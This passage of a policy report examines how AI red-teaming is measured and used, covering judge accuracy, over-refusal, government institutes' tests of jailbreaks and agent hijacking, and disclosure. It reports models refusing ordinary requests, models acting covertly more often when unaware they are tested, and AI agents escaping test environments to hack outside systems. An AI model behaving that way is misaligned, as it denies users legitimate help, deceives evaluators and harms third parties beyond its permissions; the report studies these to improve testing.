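Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. They liken breaking this condition to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply is the same mistake. To avoid it, testers have to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what the attacker knows and can do.

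The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate must be an accurate estimate of that quantity. Using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee this. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail exactly half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. It still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes:

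| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Failures the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe replies the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

Something like this happened when researchers tested Claude 2.1. The model had an unusual way of responding safely, which their judges often mistook for a harmful answer. Such errors were rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method, which few studies do. Testers also need to save every reply and judgement, because a summary percentage usually can't be corrected afterwards.

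These conditions apply only when someone uses red-teaming to measure how often attacks succeed. If a tester just wants to show that the lender's chatbot can leak a balance, one confirmed leak is enough.

The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 meets the first condition fairly well. For each model, the centre picked the most effective public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured their success rate on another, so every model faced the attacks that worked best against it. But the centre tested the US models with the developers' filters switched on, as customers get them, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters. That is the right comparison for a firm choosing between a US service and a model it would run itself, but not for judging which developer trained its model to be safer.

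### The network's common rules

Governments have begun to agree on how to run and report tests, though not yet adversarial ones. In July 2026, a network of public testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, including the American and British institutes, completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The document leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether an attack success rate of 3% is acceptable. Much of its advice would still improve a red-teaming report:

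- Check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample of replies.
- Choose between an average and a worst case according to the purpose of the test, and state how repeated tries count.
- Give a margin of error with every result.
- Keep full records of the model's replies and the judge's decisions, along with the model version, the company hosting it and the settings.

A model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it, which is easy to overlook. For example, a host may run a compressed version to save money. The network advises evaluators to check that they can roughly reproduce published scores before trusting their own. The US centre made this kind of check for its GLM-5.2 tests by reproducing two of the developer's results.

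The network also suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that agreement is a poor substitute for the human check. But human checking is expensive, and the network has not settled which steps a small evaluator may skip. A companion piece by the French institute, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), suggests first asking what decision the test is for and which results would change it, then starting with light tests. If the lender will withdraw its chatbot after any confirmed leak, it can stop testing at the first one and avoid paying to measure the rate accurately.

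The network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

### Turning discoveries into repeatable tests

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company turns a red-teamer's finding, which may be a single conversation, into a test it can run again. Red-teamers record the prompt and the response, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. Staff then decide whether the response breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave, because a judge can't score a response until somebody has decided what a good one looks like.

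Red-teamers testing the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs. DALL-E 3 uses a language model to turn the user's request into instructions for the image generator. The new test used a GPT-4 classifier to check that this language model either refused a forbidden request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable.

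A discovery can also lead to a broader test. Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in schemes such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encode or compress a message so that another model could read it.

Repeatable tests take little effort to run on every new version, and they show whether an old fault has come back. But they become less useful over time. Developers keep changing their products, so last year's test may cover a feature that no longer works the same way, and attackers keep looking for new methods. Developers also train their models on known attacks, and a published test can end up in training data by accident. A model may then pass because it has seen the questions, and such a pass can be misleading. Samvelyan and colleagues' repaired model, for example, resisted nearly all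 the old prompts but often failed against a new search.

Keeping a test secret slows this ageing but makes its results harder to check. The US and British attacks on AgentDojo are now part of Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public version of the test that anyone can run, including developers who want to train against it. The US centre keeps its newer hijacking test private. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods fully enough for others to understand and trust the results, but withhold sensitive test questions and details of successful attacks.

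Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more knowledgeable, people will need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. This would also affect automatic judges, because testers check them against human labels.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless. Less extreme over-refusal is common enough to matter. If the lender responds to its test results by blocking every message that mentions someone else's account, the chatbot will also refuse a customer who asks how to add a partner to a joint account.

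A bad set of prompts can reward this behaviour. On the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, a model would improve its score by refusing to give advice on dating apps. They note that researchers increasingly question treating refusal as safety.

The lender can measure over-refusal by pairing each adversarial prompt with a similar-looking harmless one, then reporting both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests the chatbot refused. AgentDojo does something similar for agents, measuring both how well they complete ordinary tasks and how well they resist attacks. With both figures, the regulator can see whether a fix made the chatbot safer or just less helpful.

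Unwanted refusals also distort capability tests, and the network knows of no reliable way to prevent them. It advises evaluators to read the records of failed runs and use software to search for typical refusal phrases.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Some models write in their answer or reasoning that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a 9% rate of such statements from Anthropic's report on its model Opus 4.7.

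A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

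How much test recognition affects an attack success rate depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose testers measure a rate of 3%, and the model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of the tests, its failure rate in the rest is 3.3%, a negligible difference. If it recognises half of them, its failure rate in the rest is 6%. Testers can count only the cases where the model mentions its suspicion, and the network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. The network considers measuring such unstated recognition an open research problem.

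Evaluators can at least report how often a model mentioned being tested, as the network recommends, and give the success rate with and without those runs. They can also make their tests look more like ordinary use. The lender can do this more easily than an institute that must invent a company for an agent to attack, because the lender can build its adversarial prompts into real customer conversations, with the names and account details replaced.

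## How findings reach developers, guidance and law

A lender can quickly repair a leak it finds in its own chatbot, but a government institute can't repair a weakness it finds in a frontier model, because the model belongs to someone else. The institute can tell the developer privately, pass its findings to officials who write guidance, help draft a technical standard, or publish a report for ministers and legislators. Evidence of a weakness may also reach a regulator with the power to fine the developer.

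Private reports to developers have the best record. With guidance, standards, public reports and enforcement, it is often hard to tell whether a finding caused a decision or merely came before it.

### Private reports and quick repairs

When the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of the results of this work, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

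| Testers and target | What they reported | What the company did | Repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | Fixed both within one business day | None mentioned |
| AISI, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changed the product, its enforcement of its policies, and the training of its classifiers | Repeated rounds from May to August 2025 |
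| Both institutes, Anthropic's classifiers | Several kinds of weakness, before and after release | Patched some and redesigned the safeguards in response to one | Several versions tested, but no results for individual repairs |

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The two flaws could in some circumstances have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers initially thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting the flaws. After further analysis, they found a method that bypassed those protections about half the time, and they reported it to OpenAI immediately.

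The link between finding and repair is clear here, because OpenAI received a specific report and fixed the flaws it described a day later. But OpenAI doesn't mention the centre trying the attack again afterwards, so outsiders don't know whether the repair worked.

AISI's work on biological safeguards included much more retesting. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, then attacked it again after OpenAI strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week. AISI also found settings that let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them.

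According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, and would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Neither organisation has published success rates from before and after, and OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. AISI can therefore take credit for particular repairs, but the overall improvement probably had several causes. In February 2026, however, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

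Anthropic made the deepest change. Government testers attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters designed to detect jailbreaks, and one attack got harmful conversations past them. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than that attack alone. This is usually the better response, because a narrow repair may stop only the attacks that testers have already found.

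Officials can also help develop safeguards without first finding a flaw. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, on a classifier that detects attempts at nuclear misuse. The company runs it on real conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing matters because a private report to OpenAI doesn't help a competitor with the same weakness.

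### From incidents to official guidance

Guidance can help people who took no part in a test, but readers can rarely tell which finding led to which advice. In Spain's sandbox, for example, participants' data stay confidential, so an outsider can't trace a recommendation in the country's guidelines back to the product that prompted it.

The link is much easier to see in AISI's rules for its own testers. When AISI disclosed the July incident, it promised to make specific changes before resuming its riskiest cyber tests, and on 1 October it announced that it had made them. That earlier promise leaves little doubt that the incident led to the changes. But these rules bind only AISI, not other testers.

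Australia's guidance on test environments reaches more organisations, but what prompted it is less certain. The year's incidents may well have, though the order of events can't prove that. The government's acceptance of a review two days before the guidance probably didn't prompt it, because an agency is unlikely to write guidance in two days.

Britain's medicines regulator is at an earlier stage. Makers of medical scribes have recommendations, but they will not have new official guidance until the Airlock's third phase produces it from the earlier findings.

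### AISI's paper on best practice

A technical standard describes how to do something in enough detail for a company to follow it and an outsider to check. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on three years of testing and research to set out the practices it considers most urgent for developers. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks emerge while a model is still in development.

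Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, calls the publication technical guidance, but AISI claims less for it. AISI wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" and is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Much of the experience behind AISI's paper came from test results, but the prime minister had first committed Britain, on 22 September, to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI. AISI presents the paper as part of that effort. The paper's concern about risks during development also fits the summer's incidents, in which agents attacked outsiders during tests. Those incidents may have influenced the paper, but AISI gives recent progress in AI generally as the reason for the work.

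Before any of this binds a developer, AISI and the companies have to agree on good practice, a standards body has to turn it into a standard, and then customers, insurers or the law have to require compliance. Britain has no law like the AI Act to give a voluntary standard for frontier models legal weight.

Developers may adopt practices more readily if they helped write them, and they know things about their systems that officials don't. But they may also steer a standard towards what they already do. And companies that care little about safety, which most need to follow a standard, can ignore a voluntary one.

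AISI announced in July that the international network of institutes had finished its guidance on automated tests. The guidance covers only how to measure a model, not how to build or control one.

### Reports for ministers and legislators

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of tests. AISI reported that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. It also reported that models had progressed in cybersecurity from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some that usually require over ten years of experience. A minister can understand such results without knowing how an attack success rate works, but they measure capabilities, not the strength of safeguards.

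The UK government said in a factsheet that it would use the report to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers. AISI's findings also inform the government's daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. This describes how officials intend to use the evidence, but it doesn't identify any decision that the evidence changed.

The government became more open to legislation between March and September 2026. The Trends Report came out before this shift, but so did the news that AI agents had broken into real companies, which probably influenced the government more. Utah's law on mental health chatbots also followed work on the subject in the state's sandbox. That timing makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show what legislators learned from the sandbox.

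Summaries can also leave out information that legislators need. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department. The number is some evidence that the institute is worth its budget, but a member of Parliament deciding whether to make testing compulsory would also want to know how many of the vulnerabilities were serious and whether any company had refused to fix one.

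### Brussels considers a formal case

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect three days later.

The Commission's AI Office sent the companies requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

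On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

So far, the Commission has made two companies answer questions. It has not established that either broke the law, and it has not fined anyone. Its October requests cannot explain all the security improvements since the summer, because Anthropic described changes it had made well before then, in roughly the first month after its disclosure. The prospect of a fine of up to 3% of annual sales may have encouraged those changes, but the embarrassment of having hacked three organisations would have encouraged them too.

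A formal case could fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to people familiar with its thinking. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended use, and nobody had planned a trial on Hugging Face.

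If the exemption applies, a developer could test a dangerous model carelessly and face no penalty under the Act until the model went on sale. If it doesn't, the Commission could fine the companies, but they disclosed these incidents themselves, so fines might discourage other developers from disclosing theirs. Full immunity for any developer that discloses an incident, however, would remove much of the reason to be careful. The EU's sandbox rules avoid both problems by protecting firms from fines only if they follow an agreed plan in good faith, but neither company was testing under such a plan.

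This case is evidence that disclosed failures can lead to enforcement. But government testers didn't find the weaknesses behind it, so it doesn't yet show that a regulator will act on government test results.

### Confidential results

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the public record of what the US and British institutes had found when testing their systems. NIST (2025) credited the US centre's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, then referred readers to the companies' own posts. The AI Security Institute did the same. The two posts are unusually open, but each company chose which flaws to describe, and neither listed any that were still unfixed.

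Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer that expects its weaknesses to appear in the news will give testers less access, and details of an unfixed flaw help attackers. Computer security specialists usually balance secrecy and openness through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes.

In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the same approach could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is deciding when a repair is complete. A software company can often fix a flaw permanently, but a jailbreak may work again once reworded, and it may also work on a competitor's model. Publishing a jailbreak could therefore remain risky long after the first developer has repaired its product.

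The confidentiality rules of the EU and Singaporean sandboxes cause a similar problem. If two lenders use chatbots built on the same model, the second may repeat a failure that the first has already discovered.

### Too technical or too late

The ChatGPT Agent test shows how a correct technical report can mislead the person who has to act on it. Halfway through the test, the US centre would have told an official that attackers couldn't use the flaws. The testers changed their minds only after more work. An official reading an interim report needs to know whether "not exploitable" means that testers tried hard to exploit a flaw or just hadn't found a way yet.

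Readers could also misinterpret the final success rate. "About 50%" was the chance that one attack, built by experts, would work under particular conditions. An engineer would understand this, but a minister with a one-page briefing might think that half of OpenAI's customers were at risk.

The test also seems to have come too late to influence the launch of ChatGPT Agent. The centre's staff had early access, which helped them understand the system, but they red-teamed the released version. Their report still protected users because OpenAI could fix the product quickly.

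Legislation moves too slowly to deal with individual flaws. By the time Parliament has debated one, the developer will probably have repaired it or replaced the model. But legislators can use repeated findings as evidence that a kind of problem keeps returning, which may justify a duty to test or report. For that, officials need to publish results that are comparable over several years.

### The US centre stops publishing

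Officials had already withheld the report on the Arlington red-teaming exercise when, around June 2026, the US centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

Despite the halt, AISI published a joint assessment with the US centre in late July, which found that the model Kimi K3 trailed leading US models in cyber capabilities. The finding was welcome news for the US government, but one publication isn't enough to show that officials were releasing only the results they liked.

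The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, has been acting director since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

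There is a reasonable security case for secrecy. If a public report showed that a new model can find serious flaws in common software, criminals and hostile governments would know which model to rent or steal, perhaps before anyone had fixed the software. Developers may also share more with testers who don't publish. Moving staff closer to the president could help the government act faster on an alarming result. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move, and supporters think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

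The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so it isn't clear whether security was the reason for the halt.

Critics worry that political officials could alter findings, or keep them quiet to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a US agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Buyers can look up how a car performed, and its maker can challenge a mistake. If the US centre keeps its results secret, a firm choosing a model can't tell whether it did well, did badly or was never tested.

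Security is a strong reason to withhold the details of an attack and any unrepaired flaws. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place, the version tested or the general result. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, for example, AISI warned the public without explaining how to copy the attacks. AISI published that report even though it too is part of a government department, so the risk to independence comes less from where testers work than from who can stop them from publishing.

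OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Its proposal for federal legislation would have the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger centre. OpenAI has its own interest in this, since it also hopes for a single national safety regime while states are passing their own laws, but it would gain little if nobody trusted the centre's approval.

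There is no public evidence that the White House has changed or suppressed a particular finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it had, because the centre's reports remain unpublished.

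## What practitioners and policymakers need from the tools

An accurate test result can still be useless to the person who receives it. Red-teamers have described their needs in interviews, but officials' needs are harder to establish, and some can only be inferred from the decisions they have to make.

### What red-teamers ask for

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, researchers from the institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 practitioners and event participants and observed three public red-teaming events. The quoted interviews took place between August and December 2023. Models have changed greatly since then, but most of the interviewees' complaints are about how organisations run tests, and those complaints are less dated.

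Many interviewees worried about coverage. They wanted teams that understand AI, the field where people would use the system, and the users' cultures. A physician pointed out that medical exam questions, a common way to test models, don't reflect the practice of medicine. A community college student got only a general answer when she asked a model about her small home town in India, a question that testers from elsewhere probably wouldn't have thought to ask.

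Others thought developers undervalued skill in testing. One expert on AI governance complained that companies recruited people with no training in testing and then trusted their results. Both complaints can be right. A benefits adviser, for example, knows which wrong answers would hurt a claimant, but may need someone else to work out whether the model or the software around it is at fault.

The interviewees also disagreed about how much guidance to give. A list of harms keeps testers from missing known problems. But one practitioner noticed that people with a list tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. A toolkit with ready-made categories could easily have the same effect.

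In 2023, some practitioners and policymakers doubted that software could cover as much as human red-teamers. Software such as OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten them in scenarios chosen in advance. An industry practitioner also asked how the person who must act on a report can trust that the attacking model did its job, and that question still matters. Readable transcripts are part of the answer, because they let a reviewer check what the software sent and how the judge scored the reply.

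Contractors who red-teamed for companies rarely heard what happened to their findings. One security specialist called the exercise "kind of a waste of time" if developers had no process for acting on the results. A practitioner who trained models said that people like her knew how to reduce a harm but had no control over how customers used the model, while the people with that control lacked the knowledge. Findings therefore have to make sense to both groups.

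Red-teamers need protection from the content they review, too. Schwartz and colleagues want organisers to set up psychological safeguards before anyone enrols. An interviewee quoted in Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Tools can help, such as the filter that Snap, the social media company, and its contractor HackerOne used to blur explicit images until the red-teamer chose to see them.

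Two newer studies have interviewed similar people. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked 17 people about their work, including their use of automated tools. At least five of them were university researchers in their twenties. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 AI practitioners and based its questions on the datasets and articles they had published. These samples probably represent researchers better than they represent a small firm or a public agency that tests one chatbot a year.

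### What a regulator wanted to know

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires social media and search services to assess the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children. In 2024 it was considering whether to recommend red-teaming to these services. It interviewed experts, talked to firms and took part in exercises. Its paper describes four steps: assemble a team and set objectives, write the attacks and run them, analyse which ones produced harmful content, and act on the results.

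To estimate the cost of red-teaming, Ofcom imagined a large social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. The service tests whether the chatbot produces content about eating disorders, using software to expand the team's own prompts to 10,000. Twelve people spend a total of 143 working days on the test: 43 on planning, 55 on running the attacks, and 45 on analysis and the report. A tool that only speeds up the attacks would therefore leave more than half of the work unchanged. The estimate excludes the cost of computing and repairs.

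Ofcom advised firms to define the harm precisely, decide beforehand what result would count as unsafe, and test again after every major change. It also told them to keep the option of cancelling a launch. This advice was needed because experts had told Ofcom that some firms were so eager to release a product that they skipped repairs.

Ofcom's paper ends with questions for readers, which are good direct evidence of what a policymaker needs. Ofcom asked for more examples of red-teaming that led to new safeguards shown to make a model safer. It also asked what each stage costs, what it could reasonably expect of small services, and about any effects on privacy and free expression. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 partly meet the first request, though they include few results from before and after the fixes.

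Red-teaming doesn't appear in the AI strategy that Ofcom (2026) published in June. The regulator has since built a laboratory where its own staff test safety technology, and it opened a formal investigation into X's chatbot, Grok. According to Ofcom's *New priority offences*, it has also added research on AI chatbots to the suicide and self-harm chapter of its register of risks. Ofcom plans to work with private AI assurance firms and sees possible opportunities to support audits against specific legal requirements. A general attack success rate would contribute little to such an audit because it isn't tied to any legal requirement.

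### Recommendations from a mixed workshop

CSET held its workshop on AI testing in December 2024, with participants from government, universities and companies. People from all three groups wanted more transparency, both to judge individual exercises and to agree on good practices for common cases. CSET suggested that a standards body such as NIST collect and publish those practices.

One of its proposals is to measure edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into another. If testers have to change a prompt more to get past the new version of a safeguard than the old one, the safeguard may have improved. This would let officials compare the two versions, which they can't do from a list of successful attacks. But edit distance measures changes in wording, not the effort behind them, and software can rewrite a whole page in seconds.

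CSET also proposes listing what a system may do and testing whether it stays within that list, instead of listing everything it must not do. This would suit a benefits chatbot, which has few proper tasks, but would be much harder for a general-purpose model.

CSET considers making companies liable for harm their models cause, as an incentive to test well. But it says the harm is hard to quantify and that liability wouldn't necessarily make companies more open about their tests.

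### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming is security theatre, meaning a measure that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, along with the research literature and public comments sent to NIST.

Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover or how to judge it. Only three of the six exercises they studied led to the publication of specific harmful outputs. Testers with little time often returned to the risks where attacks were easy, so risks that required harder attacks may have gone untested. They concluded that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre.

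Their evidence came from public documents about early exercises, and they acknowledged that companies may do more in private. Government testers have since found flaws that developers fixed within a day, so this testing is hard to dismiss as theatre. Still, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the worry.

A practical way to judge a test is to ask whether a bad result could change anything. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers, including what level of risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems found and how to check that the fixes worked. A firm that answers these in writing before the test will find a bad result harder to ignore.

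### Which needs are documented

| Need | Who needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a product's own users and languages | Practitioners | Documented in interviews |
| News of what happened to a finding | Practitioners | Documented in interviews |
| Protection from harmful content | Practitioners | Documented by Ofcom |
| Reproducible runs | Practitioners | Recommended by researchers, including Feffer and colleagues |
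| Readable transcripts | Practitioners | Inferred from the need to check automated attackers and judges |
| Evidence that testing works, and its cost | Policymakers | Documented: Ofcom asked for both |
| Comparable results | Policymakers | Documented by Ofcom and CSET |
| Severity and likelihood | Policymakers | Inferred: firms use both to decide on repairs, according to Ofcom |
| Stated uncertainty | Policymakers | Inferred from the ways a bare percentage can mislead |
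| A link to a legal duty | Policymakers | Inferred: a regulator needs a legal basis to act |

The inferred needs may be just as important. Officials may not ask for a margin of error because nobody has shown them how much it could change a decision. But a toolkit maker should check these needs with officials before building features around them.

### What existing toolkits provide

Several free toolkits already meet many of the practitioners' needs:

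| Toolkit | Coverage | Repeating and reading a run | What an official could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (AI Verify Foundation, Singapore) | Ready-made tests, and a way to send one prompt to several models at once | Saved tests and conversations | A report that grades the results |
| Inspect (AISI) | Ready-made tests, and tasks that testers program themselves | A log of each run, with a viewer for reading it | Scores with a margin of error |
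| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Goals that testers set, with software to reword or translate prompts | A database of prompts, replies and scores | Little without further analysis |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Probes for many known weaknesses | A log of attempts, and a list of the successful ones | A score for each probe |

A benefits office that wants to quickly check its chatbot for well-known weaknesses could start with garak. If it wants to check the chatbot's advice on the office's own rules, it will have to write its own test cases, whichever toolkit it chooses. Most of the toolkits also require some programming, which may be a bigger barrier for a small agency than any missing feature.

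Policymakers also need to know the severity and likelihood of harm and the relevant legal duty, which no toolkit can fill in automatically. Severity depends on what happens to someone who gets a bad answer, likelihood depends on how people actually use the product, and the legal duty varies by country. Someone who knows the service has to add this information to the test results.

### One finding, written out

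The following record describes an invented finding about an invented benefits chatbot. The agency's software sent the messages, and its staff checked the replies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot confirms a wrong deadline for appeals |
| Target version | Version 4.2, with instructions dated 2 November 2026; tested on 24 November |
| Access | A test copy with invented claimants; testers could read the instructions but not change the model |
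| Prompt family | A claimant suggests a deadline that is too late and asks whether it is right |
| Tries | 200 different messages in English and 200 in Polish, sent once each |
| Failures | English: 4, or 2% (95% range: 0.8% to 5%). Polish: 30, or 15% (range: 11% to 21%) |
| Limit set before the test | 1% in each language |
| Repeat | 27 of the 34 failing messages failed again on a second try |
| Judge check | Two bilingual caseworkers read all 400 replies. They confirmed 31 of the 37 that the software had flagged and found 3 that it had missed |
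| Severity | High: a claimant who trusts the answer may lose the right to appeal |
| Likelihood in real use | Unknown: nobody has counted how often claimants suggest a wrong deadline |
| Affected rule | The agency's duty to tell claimants the correct deadline |
| Repair | The head of digital services will have the chatbot take deadlines from the claimant's decision letter |
| Retest date | 15 January 2027, with the old messages and new ones |

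An engineer can use this to reproduce the fault, and an auditor can check the judge's work. A minister needs something shorter:

> The benefits chatbot sometimes confirms a wrong appeal deadline when a claimant suggests one. In a November test, it did so for about 15% of such messages in Polish and 2% in English. Claimants who believe the answer could lose their right to appeal, and the agency could be breaching its duty to give them the correct deadline. Officials do not know how many people this has affected, because the test used invented messages that all contained a wrong deadline. They recommend that the chatbot stop answering questions about deadlines until it passes a new test on 15 January.

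The summary leaves out the version number and the judge check, since neither would change the minister's decision. It keeps the explanation of what the test measured, because the minister might otherwise tell Parliament that 15% of Polish-speaking claimants had received wrong advice.

### Openness against misuse

The people who find weaknesses often want companies to publish more about them. One practitioner quoted in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* said that being as open about findings as is safe would make the biggest difference. But, as with the government institutes' reports, publishing details of a fault before it is fixed helps attackers.

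Both secrecy and openness can distort testing. Contractors who had signed confidentiality agreements often chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, because they wanted to remain free to speak about it publicly later, so the company could miss the fault. But organisations that expect publicity may make their tests easier. In conventional security exercises, some have taken machines offline beforehand to avoid an embarrassing result.

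How much to publish should depend on the finding. The agency could release its entire record, including the 400 messages, because knowing that the chatbot gets deadlines wrong doesn't help a criminal. If the same chatbot revealed claimants' addresses, the agency would have to withhold the messages that extracted them until it fixed the fault, but it could publish the rest. A toolkit could support this by letting testers mark each field as public, delayed or confidential when they record a finding.

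For some harms, the law restricts testing as well as publication. Ofcom warned in 2024 that firms could not directly test whether a model produces child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing it is a crime in the UK. In a November 2025 memorandum, the UK government acknowledged that developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed. It proposed letting ministers create legal defences for authorised testers. These could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Foundation recorded 199 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 426 in 2025.

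The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or possess software designed to generate such images. The Act gives Ofcom's staff a defence when they do the regulator's online safety work, but neither the offence nor the defence was in force when it received Royal Assent. Testers first need permission, so better software can't solve this problem. Limiting permission to approved organisations is sensible for material this harmful, but it prevents independent researchers from checking their results.

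### A single score against honest uncertainty

Ministers and managers like a single number because they have one decision to make. Ofcom encourages firms to calculate an attack success rate and set a limit for it. But the benefits test has no obvious single rate. The testers sent equal numbers of messages in each language, and the chatbot failed on 8.5% of the 400. If only 5% of the relevant messages from real claimants are in Polish, the weighted failure rate is about 2.7%. A Polish speaker couldn't use either figure to judge how far to trust the chatbot.

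Even a single reply may need more than a yes-or-no verdict. The safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a refusal from a reply that shows the model didn't understand the request. Both kinds of reply are harmless today, but a more capable model might understand the same request and comply. Ofcom describes this scale alongside simpler ones that score each reply only as safe or unsafe.

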